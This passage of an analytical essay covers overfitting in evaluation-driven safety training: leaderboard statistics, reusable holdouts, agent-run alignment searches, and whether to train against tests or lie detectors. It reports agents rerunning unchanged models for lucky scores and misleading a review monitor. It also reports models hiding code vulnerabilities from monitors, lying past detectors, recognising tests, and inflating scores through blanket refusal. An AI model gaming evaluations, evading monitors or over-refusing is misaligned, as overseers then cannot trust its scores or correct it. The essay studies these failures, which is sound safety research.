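*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a loop much closer to evaluation-driven fine-tuning. In each round, automated attackers find prompts that make the current model answer unsafely, and the system trains candidate models on those failures. It accepts a candidate only if safety improves and its scores for answering harmless requests and following instructions stay within a set tolerance of the initial model's. Comparing each candidate with the initial model prevents small losses from adding up from round to round.

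The loop accepted one to three rounds for each of four models. On the final tests, the rate of answering harmless requests rose by 2.8 and 2.0 points in two models and fell by 2.8 in the other two. Instruction-following fell by 1.3 to 2.1 points. The acceptance rule did not cover scientific knowledge. On GPQA-Diamond, which tests this knowledge, Ministral's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 66.2%, while the other three models stayed level or improved.

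Ministral answered ten fewer of the 198 questions correctly in a single run. That drop may be partly luck, but its score on a broader knowledge test also fell, by 3.3 points. Zheng and colleagues compared only the first and last models on these tests, and Ministral went through only two accepted rounds, so the results cannot show whether such losses would keep growing.

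## Overfitting from reusing one evaluation

Running the loop many times can let unmeasured behaviour drift, and it can also make the measurement less reliable, so that the score rises while the behaviour it is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. A test gives an unbiased estimate only if its questions had no influence on the model, and they do influence it once a developer uses the results to decide what to try next and which version to keep.

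A model can overfit to the particular questions in a test or to the benchmark's format or style. Testing it on new questions of the same kind reveals only overfitting to particular questions. Most of the mathematics concerns this kind of overfitting, but recent fine-tuning experiments suggest that overfitting to format and style can matter more.

### The luckiest of 150 models

Suppose a developer trains 150 equally good models, each of which would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and tests them all on the same 500 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, so most scores fall within two or three points of 80%.

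The developer keeps the model with the highest score. The largest of 150 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected model scores about 84.7%. The extra 4.7 points are due to chance, and the model would typically score about 80% on 500 new questions.

The excess grows slowly with the number of models. It would be 3.1 points with 15 models and about 6 points with 1,500. Using a larger test reduces the excess more than testing fewer models does. With 5,000 questions, the excess for 150 models would fall to 1.5 points.

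Models trained from the same base also tend to get the same questions wrong, which reduces the effect. Shared luck moves all their scores together, so it gives none of them an advantage. If three quarters of the variance in the scores is shared, the winner's expected excess falls by half, to about 2.4 points.

### Choosing models before and after seeing the scores

In the example, the developer could have listed all 150 models before testing any of them. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound for that case. If the developer fixes k models in advance and tests them on n questions, the probability that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most

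2k × exp(−2ε²n).

Allowing a 5% chance of failure and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n)). With 500 questions, this error bound is 6.1 percentage points for one model, 9.3 for 150 and 11.5 for 15,000. The bound is of order √(log k / n), so it grows very slowly with the number of models.

The bound includes the factor k because any of the k models could score well by chance. If each new model depends on earlier scores, the bound must also count the models the developer would have tested had those scores been different. The worst-case error is then of order √(k / n). *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, points out that such a guarantee is worthless once k reaches n.

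Blum and Hardt show with a simple attack that errors of this size can happen. Their test has 500 yes-or-no questions whose answers are secret. The attacker submits random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and builds a final sheet using the kept sheets' majority answer to each question. A kept sheet is right only about 51.8% of the time, but the majority vote combines these small advantages. The final sheet would score about 62% after 150 submissions and about 71% after 500. The best single random sheet would score only 56% or 57%. On new questions, all of these methods score 50%.

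An ordinary analysis can unintentionally overfit a holdout set. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a coin flip. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into one classifier. It was over 63% accurate on both sets, although no classifier could average better than 50% on new data.

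The analyst used the holdout examples only to check each attribute and never trained on them. A developer combines choices in much the same way when they keep every batch of training data that raised the score and then train on all the kept batches together.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst consult the same holdout many times. It needs an open set of examples, which the analyst can study freely, and a holdout set that only the algorithm can read. For each model, it does the following:

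1. Calculate the model's score on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds a little random noise, return the score on the open set.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout score with some noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget is used up.

With a threshold of 4 points, the developer sees a rate of 5% for a model that refuses 5% of the open prompts and 7% of the holdout prompts. If the model instead refuses 12% of the holdout prompts, the developer sees a figure close to 12% and knows that the correction worked mainly on the open prompts.

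From most answers, the analyst learns only that the two sets agree, and the noise hides the influence of any single holdout example. The number of models the analyst can test therefore grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them overfit. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result. When 20 of the attributes carried some information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

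The method works poorly for a refusal target, because a tolerance of 4 points is almost as large as the 5% target. The formal guarantee also requires far more data than any developer has. Under the theorem's constants, it would take over 80 million holdout examples to answer 100 questions to within 4 points with a budget of ten overfitted models. Dwork and colleagues do not intend those constants for direct use, and their simulation worked with 10,000 holdout examples.

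### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a mechanism called the Ladder for competitions in which people submit models to a public leaderboard. It stores the lowest error rate so far. If a new model beats that record by more than a fixed margin, the Ladder publishes the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of the margin, and stores it as the record. Otherwise, it publishes the old record again.

Suppose the record, the lowest error rate so far, is 20% and the margin is 2 points. The Ladder reports 20% for a model with a 19% error rate, and also for one with 35%. A model with a 17.6% error rate sets a new record, which the Ladder rounds to 18%. Chance mostly produces small differences between models, and the developer never sees these.

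The proof uses the fact that each new record lowers the error by roughly the margin or more. With a margin of 2 points, there can be only about 50 records, however many models the developer submits. The list of records describes everything the developer has learned from the test. There are far fewer possible lists than possible sequences of exact scores, so the bound for models fixed in advance works again if it counts one model for each possible list.

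The table compares how the worst-case errors grow on a 500-question test. It leaves out constant factors, so only the change from one column to the next is meaningful.

| How the developer chooses models | Order of the error | 150 models | 1,500 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in advance | √(log k / n) | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| From the Ladder's answers | (log k / n)^(1/3) | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| From exact scores | √(k / n) | 0.55 | 1.73 |

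A second version of the Ladder needs no fixed margin. It compares the new model with the previous best model question by question and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. Blum and Hardt used this version to replay 1,785 submissions from a real competition, and the ranking hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already reliable. Its benefit appeared only under their attack.

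The protection weakens if one person submits from many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company with several teams working on the same model should therefore run one Ladder for all of them.

A developer who wants a refusal rate of 5% could use the distance from 5% as the error. But the Ladder returns the same result for a model that barely failed to improve and for one that overshot badly, so the developer would need a separate test to detect oscillation.

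### What happened to older benchmarks

For years researchers reused the same image benchmarks without this protection, and the worst case did not happen. The ImageNet test set has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers have published hundreds of results on it. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, carefully following the original procedures. Models generally scored lower on the new images, but little or none of the drop came from adaptive overfitting. Yadav and Bottou did the same for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found no overfitting.

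*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants could check their scores on a public test set throughout the competition. A separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Comparing scores on the two sets showed little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Several things may limit this overfitting. Similar models make similar mistakes, so testing another similar model creates less chance of a lucky score than testing an unrelated one. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that having many possible answers also makes overfitting harder. With 1,000 classes, learning that a guess was wrong rules out only one answer, whereas on a yes-or-no question it reveals the right one. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether they have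 beaten the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder themselves.

These results are less reassuring for behavioural evaluations, which often have a few hundred prompts instead of tens of thousands. The new image tests also used the same construction method as the old ones, so they could detect overfitting to particular images but not to the style of the whole benchmark.

### Research agents with limited feedback

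*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested whether searches run by AI agents lead to overfitting. Claude agents worked on eight machine-learning tasks, which included image classification, language modelling and training a reward model. The agents trained models and received scores from a validation set, while a separate holdout set was used to measure how well the models really did.

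In one experiment, agents received only one bit of feedback after each attempt, indicating whether the model had beaten the previous best. They did at least as well as agents that received full scores. Limiting feedback to one bit also lets a developer calculate a guaranteed margin of error for each new best score. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 attempts and up to seven improvements, the first new best is accurate to within about 2.4 percentage points and the seventh to within 4.7. On a 500-question test, those margins would be 7.5 and about 15 points.

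In another experiment, a model summarised an agent's successful strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent then had to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data, without access to the validation set. Summaries of 32 tokens were largely enough. A summary that short can't hold many details about particular validation examples, so most of the improvement must have come from the strategy. For one language-modelling strategy, which made about 30 changes to the default settings, a 16-token summary was still enough, but an 8-token summary was not.

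Bertran and colleagues then gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. These gains disappeared when fresh agents worked from short summaries. This test identified every overfitted checkpoint, but it also wrongly flagged 9% of those that were not overfitted. Overfitting therefore depends as much on an agent's instructions and what it can see as on the number of attempts.

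### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues applied this kind of search to alignment training. Their agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed 1,601 training methods to fix ten alignment failures in open models of 2 to 7 billion weights. Each team of agents worked on one failure at a time. The agents were told which benchmarks to improve on, what each one measured and how the untrained model had scored, but they never saw the test questions. A monitoring model read the code before training and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.

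For each failure, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks together, or separate parts of one benchmark. The basic measure is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

On one hallucination benchmark the untrained model scored 57.7%, so reaching 75% would close 41% of the gap to 100%. A method's overall score is the geometric mean of the shares it closes on each benchmark. If it closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 55% but the geometric mean is 32%. If any benchmark shows no improvement, the overall score is zero, so an agent can't score well by perfecting one test and neglecting the others.

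The table gives the best accepted method's result for each failure. It also compares a held-out benchmark, which the agents did not know about, with those they were optimising for.

| Failure | Gap closed on the optimised benchmarks | What the held-out benchmark used |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text-adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent using tools |
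| Jailbreaks | 67% | Another kind of attack and a new grader |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Another regulation, from one of the same benchmarks |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from one of the same benchmarks |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries for errors |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False premises and repeated pushback |

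Each figure is the best of typically about 150 attempts, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upwards. The benchmarks averaged around 200 questions. If a model's true score on four such benchmarks were 50%, the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods would, by chance, appear to close about 9 percentage points more of the gap than it did. That difference matters when comparing methods near the top, but it is too small to explain even the smallest gain in the table.

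### A capability check that misses moderate losses

A method also had to preserve general ability. The evaluator tested every trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 200 school maths problems (GSM8K) and 200 prompts with precise instructions (IFEval). It disqualified a method only if the 95% interval for one of these scores lay entirely below the original model's interval.

With so few questions, the check could catch only losses larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues report that instruction-following fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet all ten passed the check. No single drop was statistically clear, but a drop in all ten is hard to attribute to noise, even though some of the runs shared an original model. General knowledge held steady or improved in eight of the ten.

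If a loop compared each model only with the previous one, a check this coarse could miss a ten-point loss in every round.

### The held-out benchmark and the Petri audit

Chen and colleagues first used the held-out benchmark to test the top method from each leaderboard, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. The held-out scores had played no part in choosing these methods, so this is clean evidence that the improvements extended beyond the optimised benchmarks.

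They then chose the method with the highest held-out score from several leading methods for further study. The held-out benchmark was no longer an independent test of that method, because its high score may have been partly luck. They therefore used Petri, an open-source auditing tool, for the final test. In Petri, one model invents new scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behaviour over one, three or five turns of conversation. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 1 is safest.

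The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The audit shares no questions with the benchmarks, but it depends on one model's judgement of bad behaviour, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge.

The study reports numerical audit scores for two failures, prompt injection and deception. With three-turn conversations, the winning method lowered the prompt injection score from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to a perfect 1. It lowered the deception score from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the way, although it had closed 82% of the gap on the optimised benchmarks. The scales are not equivalent, because an audit that counts the worst moment of a hostile conversation is a harder test. Still, a developer who knew only the 82% figure would have expected a much more honest model.

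Chen and colleagues also audited weaker methods from the same two leaderboards:

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception audit | Prompt-injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Tenth percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in the audits came by the middle of the leaderboard, with almost none from there to the top, where luck has the most effect on selection. Overfitting could explain this, but the small models may also have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn in half an hour of training, or the improvement may have continued too gradually to detect with four methods. The deception method, at the bottom, had a slightly positive benchmark score but made the model worse than no training.

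### Optimising a single benchmark

An experiment in Appendix D.1 of the study by Chen and colleagues suggests that an agent can overfit to a benchmark without seeing the test questions, although the researchers write that this is impossible. The agents in that experiment optimised one benchmark instead of several, and they never saw its questions.

One team worked only on the Open Prompt Injection benchmark, where its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. The method closed 69.4% on InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others, where the negative figure means that the score got worse. The InjecAgent result does not fit Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the method was specific to one benchmark. A fairer reading is that the team could not have known in advance where the method would work.

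The jailbreak experiment was larger. Three teams of eight agents trained and scored 453 methods in total, with each team optimising a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. The researchers then measured each team's winning method on three scores the team had not optimised. For every team, one score rose and two fell, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

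One of those three scores was the share of harmless prompts that the model answered, so the average mixes safety with helpfulness, and a gain in safety could have cancelled a loss of helpfulness. But two of the three scores fell for every team, so each winner must have become less safe on at least one of the other jailbreak tests.

A model can also improve on a single jailbreak benchmark just by refusing more requests. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that increased over-refusal too much. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, while the accepted ones closed 28.6% and 43.1%. In the most extreme case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

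Neither the Ladder nor a short summary of the strategy would catch this, because "refuse almost everything" is a very short strategy, and a fresh agent could reproduce its high HarmBench score on any number of new HarmBench questions. The statistical guarantees ensure that the score is accurate for that kind of question, but not that it measures what the developer wants it to measure. To check that, the developer needs tests that differ in format and source. The study's advice is to optimise as many benchmarks as possible.

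### When the audit becomes the target

In two further runs, 12 agents spent a week on a model with 32 billion weights and another 12 spent a week on one with 72 billion. The agents now tried to improve the model's score on a Petri audit of ten kinds of bad behaviour, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The average audit rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one. Ratings improved for all ten behaviours in both models.

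Over-refusal was the main constraint in the smaller model's run. The evaluator rejected 73 of 340 submissions, 69 of them at least partly for refusing too many harmless requests. The highest overall score was 48.0, but the highest among accepted submissions was 21.6. The submission that scored 21.6 had a measured over-refusal value above the limit, and passed only because the lower end of its interval was exactly at the limit.

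The larger model's winning submission passed the check by a margin of 0.001. When agents make hundreds of submissions and the best one that passes wins, the winner tends to be very close to the check's limit. Some submissions will pass by luck, so a pass-or-fail test also becomes less reliable with reuse.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version had closed 65% of the safety gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But the 65% again comes from the same evaluation that guided the agent's attempts, and it covers only the ten failures the agent was working on.

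### Resubmitting an unchanged model

If scores vary from one run to the next, an agent can raise its best score without changing anything. After the main runs, a monitor searched the agents' work, including their written reasoning, for cheating, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of the 39 cases, an agent had submitted the same model again in the hope of a luckier result. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it repeated a method that was already effective. In the other 13 cases, agents broke the rules on training data or misled the reviewing monitor, and none of these methods reached the top three.

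The test questions stay the same in a rerun, so only randomness in the model's answers and in the grading can change the score. The possible gain is therefore smaller than in the example of 150 different models, but rerunning takes the agent almost no effort. A developer can remove the incentive to rerun by averaging repeated scores of the same model instead of keeping the highest. People also inflate scores without intending to cheat when they rerun a disappointing evaluation but not a pleasing one.

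Chen and colleagues list several limits to their results. The benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and the agents worked only on failures that such tools can measure. The study checked three kinds of general ability, so it could have missed damage to others. It did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents it monitored were also not trying hard to avoid detection.

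### Models that recognise a test

A score can also be misleading if the model behaves well only in conversations that look like tests. If all the training conversations look like tests, a model that refuses harmful requests everywhere would earn the same reward as one that refuses them only in such conversations. A held-out benchmark that also looked like a test would not distinguish the two models.

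The 2026 runs on larger models provide some evidence that optimising a model against the audit seldom made it visibly more suspicious of being tested. The judge rated every audit conversation for signs that the model suspected an evaluation, and the evaluator rejected submissions that showed clearly more suspicion than the untrained model. In the run with 32 billion weights, 63 of the 73 rejections were for over-refusal alone, so at most ten of the 340 submissions failed this check.

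This evidence is limited because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the judge can rate only what it reads. The check measured whether suspicion increased, but not whether the model's good behaviour depended on that suspicion. A developer could study this by comparing one checkpoint's behaviour in audits it appears to recognise, audits it does not appear to recognise, and conversations closely modelled on real use.

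## Training on a test compared with choosing models by it

When a model fails a safety test, the developer can train it until it passes, or discard it and train another in a different way. Both methods end with a model that passes, but the two models may not be equally safe, because training on the test can teach a model to pass without fixing the fault the test was meant to catch.

Most of the loops described so far train on what the evaluation showed. The automated agents of Chen and colleagues instead mainly kept the training methods whose models scored well, without training on the benchmark questions.

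### MacDermott's example

In 2025 Matt MacDermott argued that training on a test and choosing models by it have very different results. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay about which tests developers should train on, summarises his example. A developer has a long list of training ideas, and one in ten produces an aligned model, one that behaves as its developers intend even when nobody is testing it. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

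Suppose the developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, and discards it if it fails. Of 100 models trained this way, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. Half of the passing models are therefore aligned:

P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%.

Each attempt passes with probability 18%, so the developer needs 1/0.18, or about 5.6, attempts on average.

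Now suppose the developer trains the models with a penalty for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails has almost the same weights as some misaligned model that passes, so training only has to make a small change to get it to pass. All 100 models then pass, but only 10 of them are aligned, so a passing model is aligned with probability 10%, the same as without the test.

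The 50% figure follows from the assumptions by arithmetic, but the 10% figure also depends on a guess about where training moves the weights. Most of the disagreement is about that guess.

### Weaker tests and rarer successes

The calculation is simpler in odds. The odds that a passing model is aligned are

odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models).

In the example, multiplying odds of 1:9 by 9 gives 1:1. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds go from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2%. Choosing by the test roughly doubles the developer's chances, but about 98% of the passing models are still misaligned.

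A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, though the developer has to train more models to find one that passes both:

| Ideas that work | Test | Passing models that are aligned | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One test, right 90% of the time | 50% | 5.6 |
| 10% | Two such tests, independent | 90% | 11.1 |
| 1% | One test, right 90% of the time | 8% | 9.3 |
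| 1% | Two such tests, independent | 45% | 55.6 |
| 1% | Passes 90% of aligned and 45% of misaligned models | 2% | 2.2 |

The last row needs the fewest attempts because almost half of the misaligned models pass the test, so passing quickly is not a sign that the training ideas are good.

### Attempts that resemble one another

The 50% figure also holds only if each new idea succeeds or fails independently of the others. But the ideas usually come from one team and start from one base model, so their results may be linked.

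In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure is evidence that nothing on the list works, so the chance falls to 10% if the first pass comes on the second attempt, and to about 1% if it comes on the third. A developer who keeps going until a model passes will end up with an aligned model 10% of the time, which is no better than training on the test.

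Real lists probably fall in between. If it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work and that none do, the developer ends up with an aligned model about 35% of the time. Anyone judging the final model therefore needs to know how many earlier ones failed.

### Testing the same model again

A developer can also rerun a test hoping for a luckier result, as some of Chen and colleagues' agents did. Suppose a misaligned model has an independent 10% chance of passing each time. If the developer allows every model up to five tries and accepts a single pass, 41% of misaligned models pass, and only 21% of the accepted models are aligned. The aligned share falls to 15% with ten tries, and with unlimited tries it returns to 10%, the share before testing.

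Requiring two passes in a row instead raises the figure to 90%, just as a second independent test would. This works only if chance caused the wrong results. A misaligned model that passes because it recognises the test will keep passing however often the developer repeats it.

### Learning from each failure

Developers usually look at why the last model failed and change the training accordingly, rather than picking the next idea at random. This can teach them how to make aligned models, or only how to make models that pass the test.

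Suppose first that they learn only how to pass. Each failure raises a misaligned model's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, from 10% to 20% and so on, while the share of ideas that work stays at 10%. The model they finally accept is aligned 28% of the time. Now suppose they learn about alignment instead, so each failure raises the share of ideas that work by 10 points and the test stays as good as it was. The accepted model is then aligned 76% of the time. Both cases take about 3.2 attempts on average, so they could not tell from the number of attempts which kind of learning had occurred.

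Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a loop of this kind for models about as capable as human experts. Developers audit the model in many ways during fine-tuning. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier checkpoint, change the training and try again. The essay acknowledges that each pass selects a little for models that evade the audits. It estimates, by judgement rather than measurement, that the loop might run thousands of times without serious harm if there are many excellent and varied audits, but that a handful of passes could be too many if there are only two or three. As one precaution, it suggests introducing new kinds of audit late in the process.

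OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how developers can mix the two routes. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reported that OpenAI would not release the model because of its safety results. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, and less reliable when it described what it had done. OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to look for the cause and continue refining it. If the refinement trains directly on the kinds of test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, a later pass on those tests will be weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt.

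### The case for training on the test

Training already relies on proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the developer wants. A reward model is a proxy for people's preferences, and the example answers in SFT are a proxy for good behaviour in general. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the researcher Neel Nanda: "Everything we do in model training involves taking some proxy for desired behavior". A developer who removed the reward model from training would gain a clean test but might have hardly any models that deserved to pass it. On this view, today's division between training signals and tests has no special justification, and MacDermott's 10% is partly the result of earlier decisions about what to train on.

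The odds formula shows how far training on a test must raise the share of aligned models to do better than discarding the models that fail. In MacDermott's example, aligned models are nine times as likely to pass as misaligned ones before training and equally likely afterwards, while the share of aligned models stays at 10%. If training also raised that share above 50%, the developer would do better than by discarding failures, even though the test had become useless. With a weaker test, which aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, training would only have to raise the share from 10% to just over 18%.

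Whether training can do this depends on more than how close a failing model's weights are to those of a passing one. The developer can train on the test from the start of fine-tuning, when the model may not yet be able to fake a pass and honest behaviour may be the easiest way to pass. If habits formed early tend to last, the model may stay honest after it becomes able to cheat. Both this idea and the assumption that training always finds the disguised version of the same fault are conjectures.

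Discarding models is also expensive, so a company may not be willing to do it many times. A developer who makes at most three attempts, and releases the third model whatever its score, gets an aligned model about 23% of the time instead of 50%. With a single attempt the figure is 10%, because the developer releases the model even if it fails the test. Restarting from a late checkpoint makes each attempt cheaper, but the resulting models are more alike.

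A developer with several tests can train on some and hold back the rest. Suppose two independent tests are each right 90% of the time, and training on the first raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 30%. A model that then passes the second has a 79% chance of being aligned, and finding one takes 2.9 attempts on average. If the developer instead held back both tests and required a model to pass both, the chance would be 90%, but finding one would take 11.1 attempts. This calculation requires the second test to stay reliable after training on the first, and it may not, since a model that learns to hide a fault from one test may hide it from similar ones. For tests that read a model's internal activity, Nanda suggests training against a fixed detector and building a new one afterwards. Nanda is more worried about repeatedly updating the detector during training, because that could teach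 the model to hide the fault from any detector of that type.

### What training against detectors has done

In the 10% figure, MacDermott treats the effect of training as fixed, but experiments show that it varies. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector based on a model's internal activity to help label training data. The labels ranked undetected lies highest, then truthful answers, then detected lies. Some of the resulting models were mostly honest, and others lied in ways the detector missed. Accurate detectors, a strong KL penalty and training methods that explore less made honesty more likely.

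Training therefore rewarded undetected lies, which makes this a harsher setting than MacDermott's, where training doesn't favor misaligned models. But the models had been trained to be honest before the experiment, which made it easier for them to stay honest. The results refute any general rule that training against a detector leaves the share of honest models unchanged, but they don't show what share of honest models a developer should expect.

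Using several different detectors may make false passes harder to learn. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide security holes in code. When a monitor read only the finished code, the model used its written reasoning to devise subtler holes. The model instead used its reasoning to argue that the code was harmless when the monitor could read that reasoning too. When it was trained against both monitors at once, the model could no longer use its reasoning to succeed more often without alerting the monitor that read it. The training rewarded security holes throughout, so the experiment shows that evasion became harder, but not that the model became trustworthy.

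Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios that closely resembled an evaluation. The evaluation gave the model staged opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it originally took them 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. Training on scenarios like the test improved results on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, much as MacDermott would predict.

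The team matched that result with a twenty-eighth of the data by training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Kutasov and colleagues had used scores on the staged scenarios to choose between many datasets, and the model trained on the advice data also did better in a separate automated audit. The advice data relied on a proxy too, because Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step the rate was 19%. The best method therefore trained on one proxy for good behaviour and used a different one to choose between datasets.

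### An experiment that could decide it

Both sides can accept the odds formula. They disagree about how much training on a test raises the share of aligned models, and about how well that test and any held-out tests can still distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones afterwards. They also disagree about whether developers can afford enough attempts that differ enough from one another.

An experiment could measure the first two directly if researchers could check for the fault without the test. Lying would suit this, since Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive only if it contradicts information already in the conversation. Researchers could write varied training recipes, about a tenth of which produce honest models. They would train one group of models without the lie detector and discard those that fail it, and train a second group on the same recipes with the detector's verdict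 as part of the reward. They would then check how many of the passing models in each group were honest, and run a second detector, never used in training, on all of them.

Twenty passing models in each group would be enough to tell 50% from 10%, since the standard error of the difference would be about 13 percentage points. The first group would need about 111 training runs to produce that many. If about 10% of the second group were honest, MacDermott's assumption would hold for that detector. A share well above 10% would refute it, and a share above 50% would mean that training on the detector had worked better than discarding the models that failed it. Repeating the comparison with weaker detectors, and with the detector added early or late in training, would show which of these conditions change the result. In a third group, researchers could revise the recipe after every failure, which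 is closest to what developers do. Checking those models for honesty would show whether the researchers had learned to make honest models or only to pass the detector.

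## Retraining the reward model each round

A developer who trains a model against a detector can build a new detector once the model has learned to get past the old one. In iterated RLHF, developers similarly retrain the reward model every round on comparisons of answers from the latest language model.

### Why a fixed reward model fails

Suppose people always prefer whichever of two answers is closer to 300 words. The developers collect comparisons between answers of 100 to 250 words. The longer answer always wins, so the reward model learns that longer is better. Training the language model against this reward model lengthens its answers to 600 words. The reward model's score rises throughout, but people now like the answers less than the original ones. Researchers call this reward-model overoptimisation.

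New comparisons reveal the mistake, because the answers are now 500 to 700 words long and the shorter one wins. A reward model trained on both sets can learn that the best length is between 250 and 500 words. If the next language model writes answers of 325 to 425 words, a third set narrows the range to between 250 and 325. Each round corrects a smaller error than the one before. But a reward model trained only on the second set would learn that shorter is always better, and could push the language model towards one-line answers.

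In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect by replacing people with a "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as correct. They trained other reward models on its preferences, then optimised language models to score highly on those reward models. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the gold score first rose, roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, then fell. At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the score from the trained reward model but did not measurably improve the gold score.

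Some loops that developers call iterative keep the evaluator fixed. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collect new answers from the latest model but label them with a preference model trained in advance, because open-source developers can rarely afford human feedback. In the example above, such a preference model would keep choosing the longer answer. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead corrects the reward model for the change in the language model's answers, without new labels. This saves money, but the old comparisons contain little information about kinds of answer they don't include.

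### Early practice at Anthropic and Meta

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe early models that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team blamed too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Crowdworkers testing for harmful behaviour had chosen the more harmful of two answers, so the reward model had learned what to avoid but not what a good answer to a sensitive question looked like, and more comparisons of the same kind would not have taught it that.

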